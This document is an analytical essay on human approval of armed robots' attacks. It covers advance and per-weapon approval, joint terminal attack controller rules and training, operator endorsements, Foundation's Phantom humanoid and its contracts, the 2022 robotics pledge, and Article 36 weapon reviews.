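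The Pentagon distinguishes between the last two designs in the table. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would engage only targets that an operator had already selected. The current directive makes the same distinction in its definitions of semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

This is a sensible default for attacks on land. The pilot's information gets only seconds or a few minutes older while a weapon finishes an approved attack, but it may get an hour older during an independent search, and the weapon may then attack a target the pilot never saw. Continuing within limits also gives the enemy some influence over when human approval ends, because switching on a jammer would make a weapon stop waiting for approval. The fourth design is easier to justify at sea, against warships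 in waters that civilian vessels have left.

### Whether this is ordinary command

Those who defend advance approval compare it to artillery. A commander may approve a plan in the evening for a battery to fire at a road junction at dawn, and perhaps nobody will be watching the junction when the shells land. The law judges the commander on what she could reasonably expect and on whether she reacted to new information. A drone that checks for a tank before it strikes may be safer than a shell, which explodes whether or not the tank is there. McFarland's view that software carries out earlier human decisions supports this position.

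Opponents answer that the artillery commander chose the junction and the hour, so she can ask who uses that road at dawn. A commander who sends a drone to look for tanks chooses a description and some boundaries, and the place and time depend on where and when the drone encounters a matching object. Boulanin and colleagues see this as the central problem with autonomous weapons.

At a 2019 workshop, some experts held that users will need to exercise less control during an attack as weapons become more sophisticated. Others held that the law requires people to make judgements about value and context however good the machine is. Both groups accepted that users should, at a minimum, control how and where the weapon operates and how people interact with it.

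The artillery comparison works well for a target lock, because a person has chosen a specific object and the drone only delivers the explosive. It also works for a two-minute search of a short stretch of road, where the drone has little more room to select a target than a shell has. The comparison weakens as the search area and duration grow, until the commander is approving attacks in places she has no particular reason to think about.

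For tanks and radars, the dispute is therefore largely about how tight the limits should be, and armies could narrow it by publishing the limits they use. Attacks on people raise a further objection, that soldiers lose the freedom to show mercy, and tighter limits do not remove it. Boulanin and colleagues argue that programming a weapon to recognise a white flag would not restore that freedom. If the link is down, the operator who gave the robot its ten-minute permission cannot spare the next man who fires from the window, even if that man throws away his rifle a second later.

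## Whether one operator can authorise many types of weapon

The operator who gave the robot permission to fire for ten minutes allowed it to use only the rifle. If she had left the choice of weapon open, the robot could have fired a mortar shell at the next muzzle flash. Her order would still have covered the same window for the same ten minutes, but the shell would also have endangered people in the street and the neighbouring houses.

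### What changes when the weapon changes

The choice of weapon affects who else the operator has to think about, how long her information has to stay true, and how large a miss she has to allow for.

The rifle's danger area is a line, the mortar's is a rough circle, and the breaching charge's is mainly the room behind the door.

A less powerful weapon's danger area can extend beyond that of a more powerful one. A bullet that misses the man can kill someone more than a kilometre behind him, much farther than most mortar fragments travel. If there is a busy road 800 metres beyond the house, the rifle may endanger people there whom the mortar would not. The operator therefore cannot check only the most powerful weapon and assume that the others are safer.

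The weapons also differ in how late the operator can call off an attack. The bullet arrives in under a second. The mortar takes 25 seconds to aim and land a shell in the earlier timing, and nobody can stop the shell once it has left the tube. The breaching charge is the slowest because the robot has to drive to the door and place it, but she can call off the attack until the charge detonates.

Accuracy can vary even within one type of weapon. Gunners describe it by the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the aim point within which half the rounds land. If the errors follow a bell curve that is the same in every direction, the share of rounds that land within *r* metres of the aim point is:

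1 − 2^(−(*r* ÷ CEP)²)

Suppose the mortar's ordinary shells have a CEP of 30 metres. Only about 2 per cent would land within five metres of the aim point, an area roughly the size of a small house, and about 94 per cent would land within 60 metres. If the fragments are dangerous out to 40 metres, the operator has to consider everyone within about 100 metres of the window, an area of three hectares. A guided shell with a CEP of five metres would cut that radius to about 50 metres and the area to a quarter. Both shells might fit the same tube and appear on her screen as "mortar".

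Finally, some weapons endanger the operator's own side much more than others. American forces call mortar fire "danger close" when friendly troops are within 600 metres of the target, and take extra care with it. Soldiers in the house across the street would be well inside that distance, whereas the rifle would endanger them only if they were in its line of fire.

The table shows what the operator needs to know about each weapon if the man at the upstairs window is firing at her unit.

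| | Rifle | Mortar | Breaching charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether he is a fighter who has not surrendered, and whether the rifle is aimed at him and not at someone beside him | The same about him, whether that will still be true when the shell lands, and whether the shell is accurate enough to aim at this house | Whether fighters are using the house, which can make it a military objective, and who is behind the door |
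| Proportionality | Who is in the room, behind its walls and along the line of fire beyond | Who is in the house, the neighbouring houses, the yard and the street | Who is in the rooms behind the door, and whether the blast could bring down a wall or start a fire |
| Precautions | Whether another firing position would put a solid wall behind him, and how few rounds would do | Whether the rifle or a guided shell would do instead, and whether anyone can watch the area until she fires | Whether another entrance or a cutting tool would do, whether a warning is feasible, and how far back her own soldiers must stand |

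The last row shows a problem that arises only when a robot has more than one weapon. The operator has to compare the weapons, and each added weapon gives her more to compare. If the robot has only a mortar, she decides whether to use it or ask someone else for help, but if it also has a rifle, she has to know whether the rifle would achieve the same result with less risk.

### Controllers who clear attacks by different aircraft

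Armed forces already have people who authorise attacks with many types of weapon that they do not fire themselves. A joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) works with troops on the ground, directs aircraft that attack near them, and gives the crews permission to release their weapons. In one afternoon a controller may clear a jet to drop a satellite-guided bomb and a helicopter to fire rockets.

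This broad authority has limits. Under NATO's training standard, *Joint Terminal Attack Controller Program* (2018), a forward observer who calls for and corrects supporting fire such as artillery does not count as qualified to control an air attack. Both jobs involve finding a target and asking someone else to hit it, but the observer has not trained to direct aircraft.

Controllers use three types of control:

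- **Type 1.** The controller clears each attack separately and has to see both the target and the attacking aircraft.
- **Type 2.** The controller still clears each attack, but may be unable to see the aircraft or the target and may rely on a drone's video or another soldier's report.
- **Type 3.** One clearance covers several attacks within limits that the controller sets.

The type of control does not determine how the weapon finds its target. In what controllers call a "bomb on target" attack, the crew finds the target or a mark on it, such as a laser spot. In a "bomb on coordinate" attack, the crew sends the weapon to a map position and may never see what is there.

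Type 3 is the closest to approving a robot's attacks in advance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Armed Overwatch* describes it as blanket clearance to attack within a given area and period. Controllers often used it in the opening phase of the Iraq war. It later became very rare, especially in Iraq. A controller instructor explained to the magazine that "You really want control" in populated places. Controllers thus went back to approving individual attacks when they had more civilians to worry about, even though the aircraft had human crews who could see for themselves.

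The clearances can be very specific. Brady (2020), a military officer, gives an example based on a real strike in the air campaign against Islamic State. The controller specifies Type 2 control, single satellite-guided bombs of a named model dropped 30 seconds apart, and an attack from the north. The controller also gives the crew the location of a column of vehicles and says the nearest friendly troops are 40 kilometres to the east. The crew can check every part of this against what they see and what they are carrying.

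Brady offers the example as a misuse of the procedure. The crew had found a lawful target themselves and there was no risk of hitting friendly troops, but people hundreds of kilometres away controlled the strike by satellite radio. American doctrine partly supports him. According to the US Air Force's *Counterland Operations* (2020), the ground commander holds the authority to release weapons near friendly troops and delegates it to controllers, but rarely to aircrews. Farther from those troops, commanders may delegate it to the aircrew, who then follow the rules of engagement and the identification standards without further clearance. A later revision cut the publication's detail on carrying out close air support because that detail repeated other doctrine, according to the US Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-03, Counterland Operations*.

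The extra approval therefore depends on the distance to friendly troops, not to civilians. Avoiding excessive civilian harm is one of the stated reasons for coordinating closely with ground forces, but a village 40 kilometres behind the front may have as many civilians as one beside it. An army that copied this rule for robots could require a second person's approval near its own soldiers but not where only civilians were at risk.

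### Who knows what about the weapon

Controllers can approve so many types of weapon partly because the ground commander and the aircrew do much of the work. The ground commander decides what the attack should achieve and accepts the risk to his own troops. The controller recommends a weapon that would achieve that aim within the rules of engagement, and checks that the target's location is accurate enough for that weapon. The aircrew know which weapons they are carrying, how to set them and which direction of attack suits them. They read the critical details back to the controller before attacking.

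For planned attacks, specialists called weaponeers work out which munition, fuze and aim point would achieve the intended effect. Other analysts estimate the collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and civilian objects. The American method has five levels. At the lower levels, the analysts check whether anything civilian is within the danger area of a broad class of weapon. At higher levels, they consider the particular munition, its fuze and the direction of attack, and at the last they estimate how many civilians the strike might kill or injure. They can stop as soon as they find the risk low enough. The method does not cover passers-by or weapon malfunctions.

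The F-16 pilot in Ekelhof's ICRC post had the results of this work before he took off. But Ekelhof writes that when a target appears during the mission, crews receive only the information they need for an effective attack, and may not even know what type of target they are hitting. The controller on the ground may have to work out the rest from reference tables, training and a short radio conversation.

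Nobody has recommended a weapon or estimated the harm in the case of the man at the window. Software could save time by drawing each weapon's expected danger area on the operator's screen. But it would not show her who was inside a house in that area, and she would need to know where its estimates tend to be wrong.

### How controllers qualify and stay current

A controller's training is measured in "controls". In each one, the trainee directs at least one real or simulated aircraft in an attack on a ground target. The table compares the alliance's standard with the US Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023).

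| | NATO | US Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| First certification | A course, an evaluation and 12 successful controls, six of them with live aircraft | A course and minimum numbers of controls in each category; then unit training and an evaluation before independent work |
| Staying current | 12 controls in 12 months, with no gap longer than six months | A minimum in each category every six months |
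| Real or training munitions | One control a year | One control every six months, with an actual release |
| Evaluation | At least every 18 months | At least every 18 months |
| One category lapses | An instructor supervises controls in that category | A qualified controller supervises controls in that category |
| A long lapse | Loss of certification after more than 24 months without qualification | All tasks again under an instructor after 24 months |

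Under both sets of rules, controllers lose the right to work unsupervised one category at a time. A NATO controller who has not practised with a laser designator needs an instructor beside him for laser attacks, but may still control night attacks alone. However, if he fails any task in the evaluation, he fails the whole evaluation.

The categories mostly describe whether the controller directs the attack by day or night, with a jet or a helicopter, with a laser or an infrared pointer, and with his own eyes or another observer's. None specifies a particular munition, so a controller could meet the alliance's yearly minimum without directing a rocket attack. Trainers teach the capabilities and limits of bombs, guns, rockets and missiles mainly in the classroom, and the pass mark is 80 per cent. American trainers must also use practical exercises to reinforce how to match weapons to targets.

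One control can count in several categories, which keeps the burden manageable. The alliance's yearly minimums add up to 28 entries, but a controller can complete them all in 12 controls. For example, a night attack by a jet on a laser-marked target counts towards the night, jet and laser minimums. Instructors training robot operators could combine categories in the same way, with a night exercise in which the rifle jams and the operator must decide whether the mortar is an acceptable substitute.

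NATO also has a useful rule for equipment that a country does not yet own. Controllers study it in a lesson or practical exercise, but they do not count as fully trained and may not do the task unsupervised until they have trained with the equipment itself. If an army applied this rule to robots, an operator who had only attended a lecture on the mortar could not approve mortar fire alone.

### What the precedent shows

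Terminal attack control is good evidence that one person can approve attacks with weapons that differ greatly in size, guidance and effect. It also shows how much training armed forces consider necessary for this. In addition to the initial course, the US Air Force normally gives a newly certified controller up to 180 days to complete training with a unit, and a controller who keeps failing may have to leave the career. An infantry soldier who learned to operate a robot in a fortnight would have the same range of weapons with far less training.

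The precedent is weaker evidence for robotic weapons, because when a controller clears an attack, a trained human still has to release the weapon. That person knows the munition better than the controller does, may see the target from another angle, and can refuse. If a controller asks for a bomb that is too large for the street, an experienced pilot can suggest a smaller one. A robot could object only if it were programmed to, and its software would detect only the problems its engineers had anticipated. The robot's operator therefore needs some knowledge of the weapon that a controller can do without.

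A human crew does not catch every error either. In December 2001, near Kandahar in Afghanistan, an American bomber dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the team that had called for it, killing three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies. According to a *Washington Post* report the following March, the controller had already directed a Navy jet against the Taliban position and then recalculated the position's coordinates in the format the bomber's crew needed. The battery in his satellite-navigation receiver then died. After he replaced it, the device displayed its own location, as designed, but he did not know it would.

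The accident had more to do with the controller's equipment than with his judgement of the target. He knew where the enemy was, but switching from one aircraft to another required an additional step, and the mistake occurred after that step. The bomber's crew had little reason to refuse, because the coordinates looked correct and they could not see the people there.

### Three ways to word an approval

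Pressing the button on the operator's screen might approve an attack on a target and leave the robot free to choose the weapon. It might instead approve the target and one weapon together, or a class of weapons within limits, such as bullets only, from this position, up to five rounds. The table compares these three options against the six conditions for a meaningful approval, assuming in each case that the operator has selected a particular target.

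| Condition | "Engage this target" | Target and weapon together | Class of weapons within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | Can meet it | Can meet it | Can meet it |
| Knowledge of the weapon's effects | Fails, unless she has considered every weapon the robot might use | Meets it if she knows this weapon and this ammunition | Meets it if she knows the limits and everything in the class stays within them |
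| Enough time | Quick to press, but slow to check properly | One weapon to check, and a new request if the robot has to change | One check covers every weapon in the class |
| Real freedom to refuse | Depends on her orders; she cannot reject only the weapon | Depends on her orders; she can reject the weapon and keep the target | Depends on her orders; she can exclude weapons beforehand |
| A refusal that takes effect | Meets it only if the robot cannot fire any weapon after a refusal | Also needs a block on substituting another weapon | Also needs reliable enforcement of the limits |
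| Answerability | Weak, because nobody chose the weapon for this place | Strong, if the log records the ammunition | Shared with whoever defined the class |

Headquarters practice gives some support to the order "engage this target". Ekelhof notes in the ICRC post that when staff at the operational level develop and approve a target, they do not yet consider the weapon. But their approval only allows planning to continue, whereas on the robot the same approval would lead straight to a shot. In a headquarters, weaponeers, damage analysts and a commander still have to consider the weapon before anyone fires.

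The wording also resembles mission command, which Hepworth and colleagues summarise as "what not how". Mission command depends on trusting the subordinate to be competent at the particular task. A mortar crew that receives a vague order can ask who lives near the target. The robot can choose a weapon well only if its software has a good estimate of the harm each one would do there, and it would then be doing much of the proportionality assessment that the ICRC reserves for humans.

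One defence of this form is that the operator could approve fire only when every weapon on the robot would be acceptable. That works for a tank alone in a desert but is rarely possible for a man in a house, because she would have to check the line of fire beyond him, the area around him that fragments could reach and the rooms behind the door before approving a single shot.

For explosives, the safest form of approval covers the target and the weapon together. Tank commanders already give orders this way, announcing the ammunition and the target before the gunner fires. The request on the robot's screen should specify the ammunition and not just the weapon, because the guided and unguided shells in the example need such different checks. It should also show the danger area, the time to impact and the last moment she can cancel. If the rifle jams after she has approved it, the robot has to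 get her approval again before it uses anything else.

That extra request takes time, and approving a class of weapons avoids some of the delay. Two rifles with similar ammunition could reasonably share an approval, so that the robot can switch if one jams. A class called "explosives" would be nearly useless as a limit, because it could include both a hand grenade and a large mortar shell. Boulanin and colleagues argue that the user of an autonomous weapon must be reasonably certain of its effects and able to limit them as the law requires. A class meets that standard better if engineers define it by the weapons' effects, such as how far fragments travel and what a bullet can pass through, instead of by the weapons' names.

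Class approval resembles Type 3 control, but it can be narrower. The operator can approve a class of weapons for use against one man whom she has seen. If she also approves a class of targets, she will not have seen the people the robot attacks, and all the difficulties of advance approval then apply.

### Switching between systems

In 1995 Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell published experiments in which people switched between simple judgements about letters and numbers. People were slower and made more mistakes just after a switch than when they repeated a task, even though they knew the switch was coming. Having more than a second to prepare reduced these effects but did not remove them. The delays were fractions of a second, so they would matter little to an operator who has a minute to decide. The extra errors are more relevant, since an operator who has just approved ten rifle shots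 may apply the rifle's checks to a mortar.

Common control stations are meant to make such changes easier. STANAG 4586, a NATO interoperability standard for drones, allows one ground station to work with different aircraft, at levels ranging from receiving their data to controlling the whole flight. Operators have fewer layouts to learn and armies need less equipment, but different machines begin to look alike.

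A 2006 accident shows how this can go wrong. A US border-protection Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona. Its ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator, and either could be used to fly the aircraft. The lever that controlled the engine on the pilot's console adjusted the camera on the other. When the pilot's console froze, he transferred control to the second one without first matching the levers, and the lever there was in a position that cut off the fuel. Federal investigators blamed his failure to follow the checklist, among other causes. He had much more experience with an earlier Predator than with this model.

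Neither the laboratory results nor the crash is direct evidence about people who approve fire from different weapons. The laboratory tasks were far simpler, and a single crash cannot show how often the same mistake would happen. Still, they suggest that a console can use the same controls for driving, cameras and rejecting a target, because those mean the same thing with every weapon, but should make the approvals look and feel different. For example, the operator might approve rifle fire with one action, and mortar fire with a different action after marking the danger area on the map.

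A direct experiment would be fairly easy to run. Trained operators could judge recorded scenes, some in which the rifle would be lawful but the mortar would not, and others in which the mortar would be lawful but the rifle would not. One group would see the same weapon throughout, while another would see it change without warning. The experimenters would count wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections for each weapon, and test the operators again after three months without practice. A third group would use a console with distinct approval actions, to test whether the design rule works.

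### Broad authority or a qualification for each weapon

The strongest practical argument for broad authority is that handing a decision to someone else takes time. In the timing given earlier, a rifle shot takes 21 seconds and the man stays at the window for 30. If the first operator had to pass the decision to a rifle specialist who needed another ten seconds to understand the scene, the shot would come a second too late. The specialist would also know less about what had happened before the robot stopped at the house. A small unit may also not have three operators to spare.

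A broadly trained operator can also compare weapons, as the duty of precautions requires. A mortar specialist may not consider using the rifle or know that the robot could move to a better firing position. If each specialist approves only one weapon, the weapon has already been chosen by the time a request reaches any of them, and investigators may struggle to find out who chose it. With a single operator, they know whom to ask, but it is fair to hold her responsible only if she had the training and information to choose.

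The argument for separate qualifications is that an operator's overall competence can hide weakness with a particular weapon. She may pass an overall test because she handles the rifle very well. Most of her practice will probably be with the rifle, and she may go a year without using the breaching charge. The Pentagon certifies operators on systems, so if it treated the robot as one system, a single certificate could cover a weapon she had hardly used. Qualifying her separately on every munition would close this gap, but it could take so much range time that units ignored the rules or stopped carrying some of the weapons.

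The controllers' rules suggest an arrangement between the two. An operator would first qualify to judge targets, read the robot's sensors and refuse attacks. She would then earn a separate endorsement for each family of weapons with similar effects: direct fire such as rifles, indirect fire such as mortars, and explosives that the robot places with its hand or arm. She would need a lesson and a practical test for a new munition within a family, and a separate endorsement for one with very different effects. Engineers would still have to test each combination of robot and weapon.

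With these endorsements, one operator could authorise many types of weapon. Each endorsement would lapse separately, as a controller's categories do. If the operator's indirect-fire endorsement had expired, the console could send mortar requests to a qualified supervisor while still letting her approve the rifle. She could still refuse the use of any weapon, because refusing does not require her to know how far its fragments travel.

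The US Air Force treats controllers as current for the whole of a deployment, and NATO lets a commander treat deployed controllers as qualified even if they cannot keep up their practice. This is reasonable for people who control aircraft every week in a war, but armies should be careful about copying it for robot operators. An operator might spend six months approving rifle fire and then receive her first request for a breaching charge, with her endorsement still valid on paper. The normal time limit on an endorsement should still apply to weapons she has not used during the deployment.

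## General-purpose robots that can use many weapons

An army can give its operators separate endorsements for rifles, mortars and breaching charges only if it knows which weapons its robots will carry. This is harder to know when a robot has hands than when its gun is bolted on. The American company Foundation Future Industries is developing a humanoid that it hopes will use any weapon a soldier can.

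### Robot, software and weapon as separate products

A weapon-agnostic platform is a robot or vehicle that can carry or handle many different weapons. A navy can test and approve a warship's Phalanx gun together with its radar, mount and software. By contrast, one company may build a weapon-agnostic robot, another may write its target-recognition software, and a third may have made its rifle decades earlier. After officials have approved all three, a soldier can replace the rifle with a grenade launcher in minutes and engineers can send new software overnight, so the robot may go into battle with a combination of weapon and software that nobody has tested.

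Armies have used a limited version of this for years. A remote weapon station is a motorised mount on a vehicle's roof that a gunner inside aims using a screen. The American CROWS mount takes several kinds of machine gun or an automatic grenade launcher. Its computer must be set for the weapon fitted, because a grenade drops much more steeply than a bullet. The list of weapons is short, and engineers have tested each one on the mount.

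Uncrewed ground vehicles use similar mounts. The Estonian THeMIS, a tracked vehicle about the size of a small car, has carried machine guns and anti-tank missiles. eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* cites Ukrainian data on more than 7,000 ground-robot operations in January 2026, most of them logistical. Some of the robots are armed, and that month three wounded Russian soldiers surrendered to one, according to The Independent (Uganda).

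Four-legged robots have also carried weapons. In 2021 the American company Ghost Robotics displayed one with another firm's rifle on its back. Two years later US Marines test-fired a light anti-tank rocket from a robot dog that appeared to be a Chinese commercial model. In both cases someone had to design a bracket and a way to pull the trigger, which gave engineers a chance to ask whether the combination was safe. A humanoid that can grip a rifle does not need a bracket, so soldiers could hand it a new weapon without involving an engineer.

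### Foundation's Phantom

Foundation, which started in San Francisco in 2024, makes a robot called the Phantom MK-1. Its chief executive is Sankaet Pathak, and its co-founder Mike LeBlanc served 14 years in the Marine Corps. When *Time* visited in February 2026, the robot held a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica of an M-16 rifle. LeBlanc told the magazine that he wants Phantom to wield "any kind of weapon that a human can", in an article that The Independent (Uganda) reprinted. The company also planned tests with a Marine Corps course in which Phantoms would place explosives on doors.

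Part of LeBlanc's argument is that the American military already owns large numbers of heavy machine guns, grenade launchers and Humvees built for human hands, which a humanoid could use without new mounts. Buildings also suit the human body. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, quoted in Zambian Observer's *Ukraine begins testing humanoid combat robots from the US*, says stairwells, ladders and narrow corridors could favour humanoids over tracked or four-legged robots.

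However, a humanoid robot is an expensive platform for a gun. Phantom uses about 20 motors to move, and a small fault in one can disable the robot. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, expects economies of scale to favour much simpler machines on wheels. The ability to use existing weapon stocks is also a weaker argument for humanoids, because remote weapon stations already fire heavy machine guns and grenade launchers from those stocks. A humanoid has a clearer advantage where it must carry the weapon upstairs, or put it down and use a tool.

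### The contracts

In April 2026 Semafor reported that Foundation had signed a $24 million deal with the Pentagon. *Time* had described the same sum as the combined value of research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force. Abdullahi (2026), in *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration*, gives a figure of at least $18 million, based on federal data that NBC Bay Area reviewed.

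When WIRED asked for details, Foundation described five contracts. It had inherited two from Boardwalk Robotics, which it bought in 2024, and the other three came through the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a non-profit research institute in Florida. Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reports that federal spending records list four such contracts worth $3.22 million under Boardwalk's name and none under Foundation's. IHMC won a Navy contract in 2025 worth about €21.5 million, according to TecnoAndroid's *Foundation, stipendi saltati alla startup di robot di Eric Trump*, and that contract may account for most of the $24 million.

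The money pays for research and does not show that the Pentagon has decided to buy armed humanoids. In *A Trump-linked startup is sending humanoid robots to the Ukraine battlefield*, Thubron describes the work as feasibility testing in inspection, logistics and weapons handling.

### The trials in Ukraine and the mortar

Foundation said in February 2026 that it had sent two Phantoms to Ukraine. Pathak later told CNBC that tests there had proved the robot's potential for moving cargo. But Focal News reported that Craig Smith, a journalist who accompanied the team, said the robots never crossed the border. The Ukrainian defence technology organisation Brave1 confirmed that no demonstrations took place. LeBlanc then wrote that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo".

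RBC-Ukraine's *Испытания в Украине помогли усовершенствовать робота Phantom MK2* still reported in November that Ukraine had received the two robots, relying on the company's account. It said trials had shown that the robots needed stronger joints, longer battery life and the ability to get up after a fall, but tests elsewhere could have revealed the same weaknesses. The company's account conflicts with those of a witness and the Ukrainian body most likely to know. Even the company describes the trials as cargo and reconnaissance work, not combat.

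There is little evidence for the claim that Phantom can fire a mortar. In a company video from May 2026, a person hands the MK-1 a shell and the robot slowly lowers it, according to TecnoAndroid. Focal News reports that during a visit in July, the robot failed to complete the loading task in 15 minutes. A human crew can fire more than ten rounds in one minute. No established news outlet appears to have confirmed that Phantom has fired a live round. Besides loading the mortar, someone also has to set it up, calculate the aim and decide what to hit.

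### What the robot can do so far

Foundation had deployed around ten robots by September 2026, Pathak said in *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times. His count included robots working with the Air Force and in car manufacturing, and the article does not describe any of them in combat. The company had once planned to build 10,000 robots by the end of the year, a goal he now called "pretty ambitious".

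The MK-1 is not waterproof, and reports put its maximum load at either 20 or 40 kilograms. *Time*'s reporters saw a Phantom collapse more than once, which would be much more serious if it were holding a loaded shotgun. Foundation's MK-2, presented in November, is protected against rain and dust and can carry 91 kilograms, according to RBC-Ukraine. Production should begin in early 2027, but that date is uncertain because the company missed its payroll on 30 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Military Robot Startup Touted $24M Pentagon Deal*.

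Handling objects is a more basic difficulty. Humanoids can now perform kung fu routines, but WIRED describes handling tasks, including picking up a gun, as a major unsolved problem. The robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks told the magazine that humanoids will need more than a decade to work reliably in complex, unfamiliar places. An anonymous roboticist who knows the company thought robots that enter buildings ahead of soldiers were already "so close to feasible".

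Customers and promoters want to move faster. Former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants a humanoid to kill a Russian soldier within six months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'* (September 2026). LeBlanc says he is in talks with the Israeli military about using at least 1,000 Phantoms in tunnels under Gaza, for tasks ranging from finding tripwires to close-quarters combat. Freedom Bunker's *“Skynet-Like” Terminator Walks Hamas Tunnels* (2026), which relays his interview with the *Financial Times*, reports that nobody has confirmed a purchase.

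Part of the disagreement is about how much the robot must do by itself. A robot needs far less skill if a person steers it and a soldier puts the rifle in its hands than if it must fight through an unknown building alone. Armies are therefore likely to get remotely controlled armed humanoids first, and those would depend heavily on an operator's approval.

### Human approval, with exceptions

Foundation supports military use of its robots as long as a human keeps the final decision on force, according to RBC-Ukraine. It does not rule out armed versions if the American military asks for them. Pathak had earlier described a looser rule to CNBC. According to Zambian Observer's account of that interview, he said most armed uses would keep some human confirmation, but the robots would have to make fully autonomous decisions in certain time-critical situations.

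That exception could be very large. LeBlanc wants robots to go through doors first so that soldiers don't have to. A gunman behind the door can shoot within a second, while the operator in the earlier timing needed 15 seconds to understand the scene and decide. If every such encounter counts as time-critical, the robot would act without approval in the task the company promotes it for.

A soldier in the doorway has to shoot quickly because he may be killed. If a robot waits and gets shot, the army loses a machine that Foundation leases for $100,000 a year. The case for autonomous fire is therefore weak when the robot is alone, and stronger when soldiers are right behind it or a gunman is threatening hostages. A commander can often avoid the need for autonomous fire by keeping her soldiers outside until the operator has looked around the room. Waiting for the operator also protects people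 whom software might misjudge. *Time* gives the example of a child who runs up holding open scissors, whom any adult would recognise as harmless.

### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They promised not to weaponise their mobile general-purpose robots, or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to check customers' intended uses when possible and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk of weaponisation. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce the law.

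The signatories were worried about robots that anyone can buy and that can reach places where people live and work. They also feared that armed versions would destroy public trust in the useful ones. This commercial concern is reasonable, because a hospital may not want a robot in its corridors if the same model carries a rifle elsewhere. Foundation's Phantom is close to the kind of robot they were worried about. According to Hindustan Times, Foundation collects data in warehouses and shipyards and uses it to train robots for war zones.

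Police in Dallas had already turned a bomb-disposal robot into a weapon in 2016, when they used it to carry explosives to a gunman and kill him. Weeks after the pledge, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use robots for lethal force (Har and Lauer, 2022, *Police can now legally use killer robots*). They reversed the decision within days, after protests.

LeBlanc argues that there is "a moral imperative" to send robots into war instead of soldiers. He and Pathak also expect rivals such as China to build humanoid soldiers whatever American companies do. Another argument is that a company that arms its own robots can design the safety features, but if it refuses, its customers may improvise. There is some evidence for this. The robot dog from which the Marines fired a rocket looked like a model made by Unitree, one of the signatories. So did a robot dog with a rifle that Chinese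 state television showed at a military exercise in 2024.

These cases show that a pledge cannot control what buyers do. It can still make arming a robot harder, because the manufacturer can withhold software, technical help and repairs. Protecting soldiers is also a better reason to send a robot through the door than to arm it, since an unarmed robot can find the gunman and show the soldiers where he is, although they may then have to fight him themselves. Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities objects more broadly in *Time*'s article that the prospect of deaths and injuries sometimes keeps countries out of war. If she is right, armies that risk fewer soldiers may fight more often.

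### When a new combination needs a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, after which the campaign group is named, requires each party to determine whether international law would forbid the use of any "new weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. This duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts it. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

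The protocol does not define these terms. Lawyers usually take a weapon to be the thing that causes harm, such as a rifle or a shell. "Means of warfare" is wider and includes the equipment forces use to operate the weapon, such as an armed vehicle and its targeting software. A method is a way of using them, such as sending robots to fire into a building before soldiers enter. According to the ICRC's 2006 guide to weapon reviews, something is new if the state has not had it before, even if other armies have used it for decades. The guide also covers weapons that a state modifies after a review.

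An army could argue that a rifle in Phantom's hands needs no review, because lawyers approved the rifle long ago and the robot is not a weapon. To see whether this works, consider what a reviewer examines:

- whether a treaty bans or restricts the weapon;
- whether it causes unnecessary suffering;
- whether forces can aim it at a particular military objective and limit its effects as the law requires.

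A bullet causes the same wound whether a soldier or a robot fires it, so the rifle's earlier legal review still holds on suffering. The review's finding on aiming may no longer apply, because the shot now depends on the robot's hands, cameras and software. Lawyers should therefore review the first pairing of robot and rifle even if each has passed separately. They would have little to add if the army later switched to a very similar rifle, but a mortar would need another review because the robot would have to aim it quite differently. The Geneva negotiators did not settle when a modified weapon needs a new review.

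A robot with hands can also pick up weapons that its own army never bought. A soldier who grabs an enemy's rifle in an emergency has training in the law and can see what he is holding. An army that wanted its robots to do the same would have to review likely captured weapons in advance. Otherwise, it would have to program the robots to leave them alone.

For software, lawyers need to know whether an update could change what the robot treats as a target, when it fires or where the shot goes. Lowering the threshold for labelling someone "armed" would matter, while reporting battery life more accurately would not. It is less obvious that an update to the walking software could matter, but a change in the robot's stance could spoil its aim. Engineers would have to test such an update before anyone could say whether the old review still applied, and Pentagon policy already requires some retesting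 after changes.

Robots that learn by imitation could make new combinations of robot and weapon much more common. RBC-Ukraine reports Foundation's claim that the MK-2's control system may need only 60 demonstrations to learn a task. A unit might then teach its robot to use a new weapon in a day, long before any legal review. An army could prevent this by letting units record demonstrations but allowing only a central office to release the finished skill.

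### Ninety combinations to test

Suppose an army wants a robot to use 6 weapons in 5 environments and 3 firing modes, such as single shots, short bursts and sustained fire. That makes at most 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 combinations, since not every weapon has all three modes.

The army requires a failure rate below 1 per cent, where a failure might be a shot outside the intended area or a dropped weapon. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 per cent at 299 trials. About 300 successes in a row therefore show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, provided the trials are independent and resemble real use.

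If no result carries over from one combination to another, the army needs 90 × 299 = 26,910 trials. With one robot and five minutes per trial, that takes about 280 eight-hour days. A seventh weapon would add 15 combinations and about 4,500 trials. An update that could affect every combination would require repeating all the trials.

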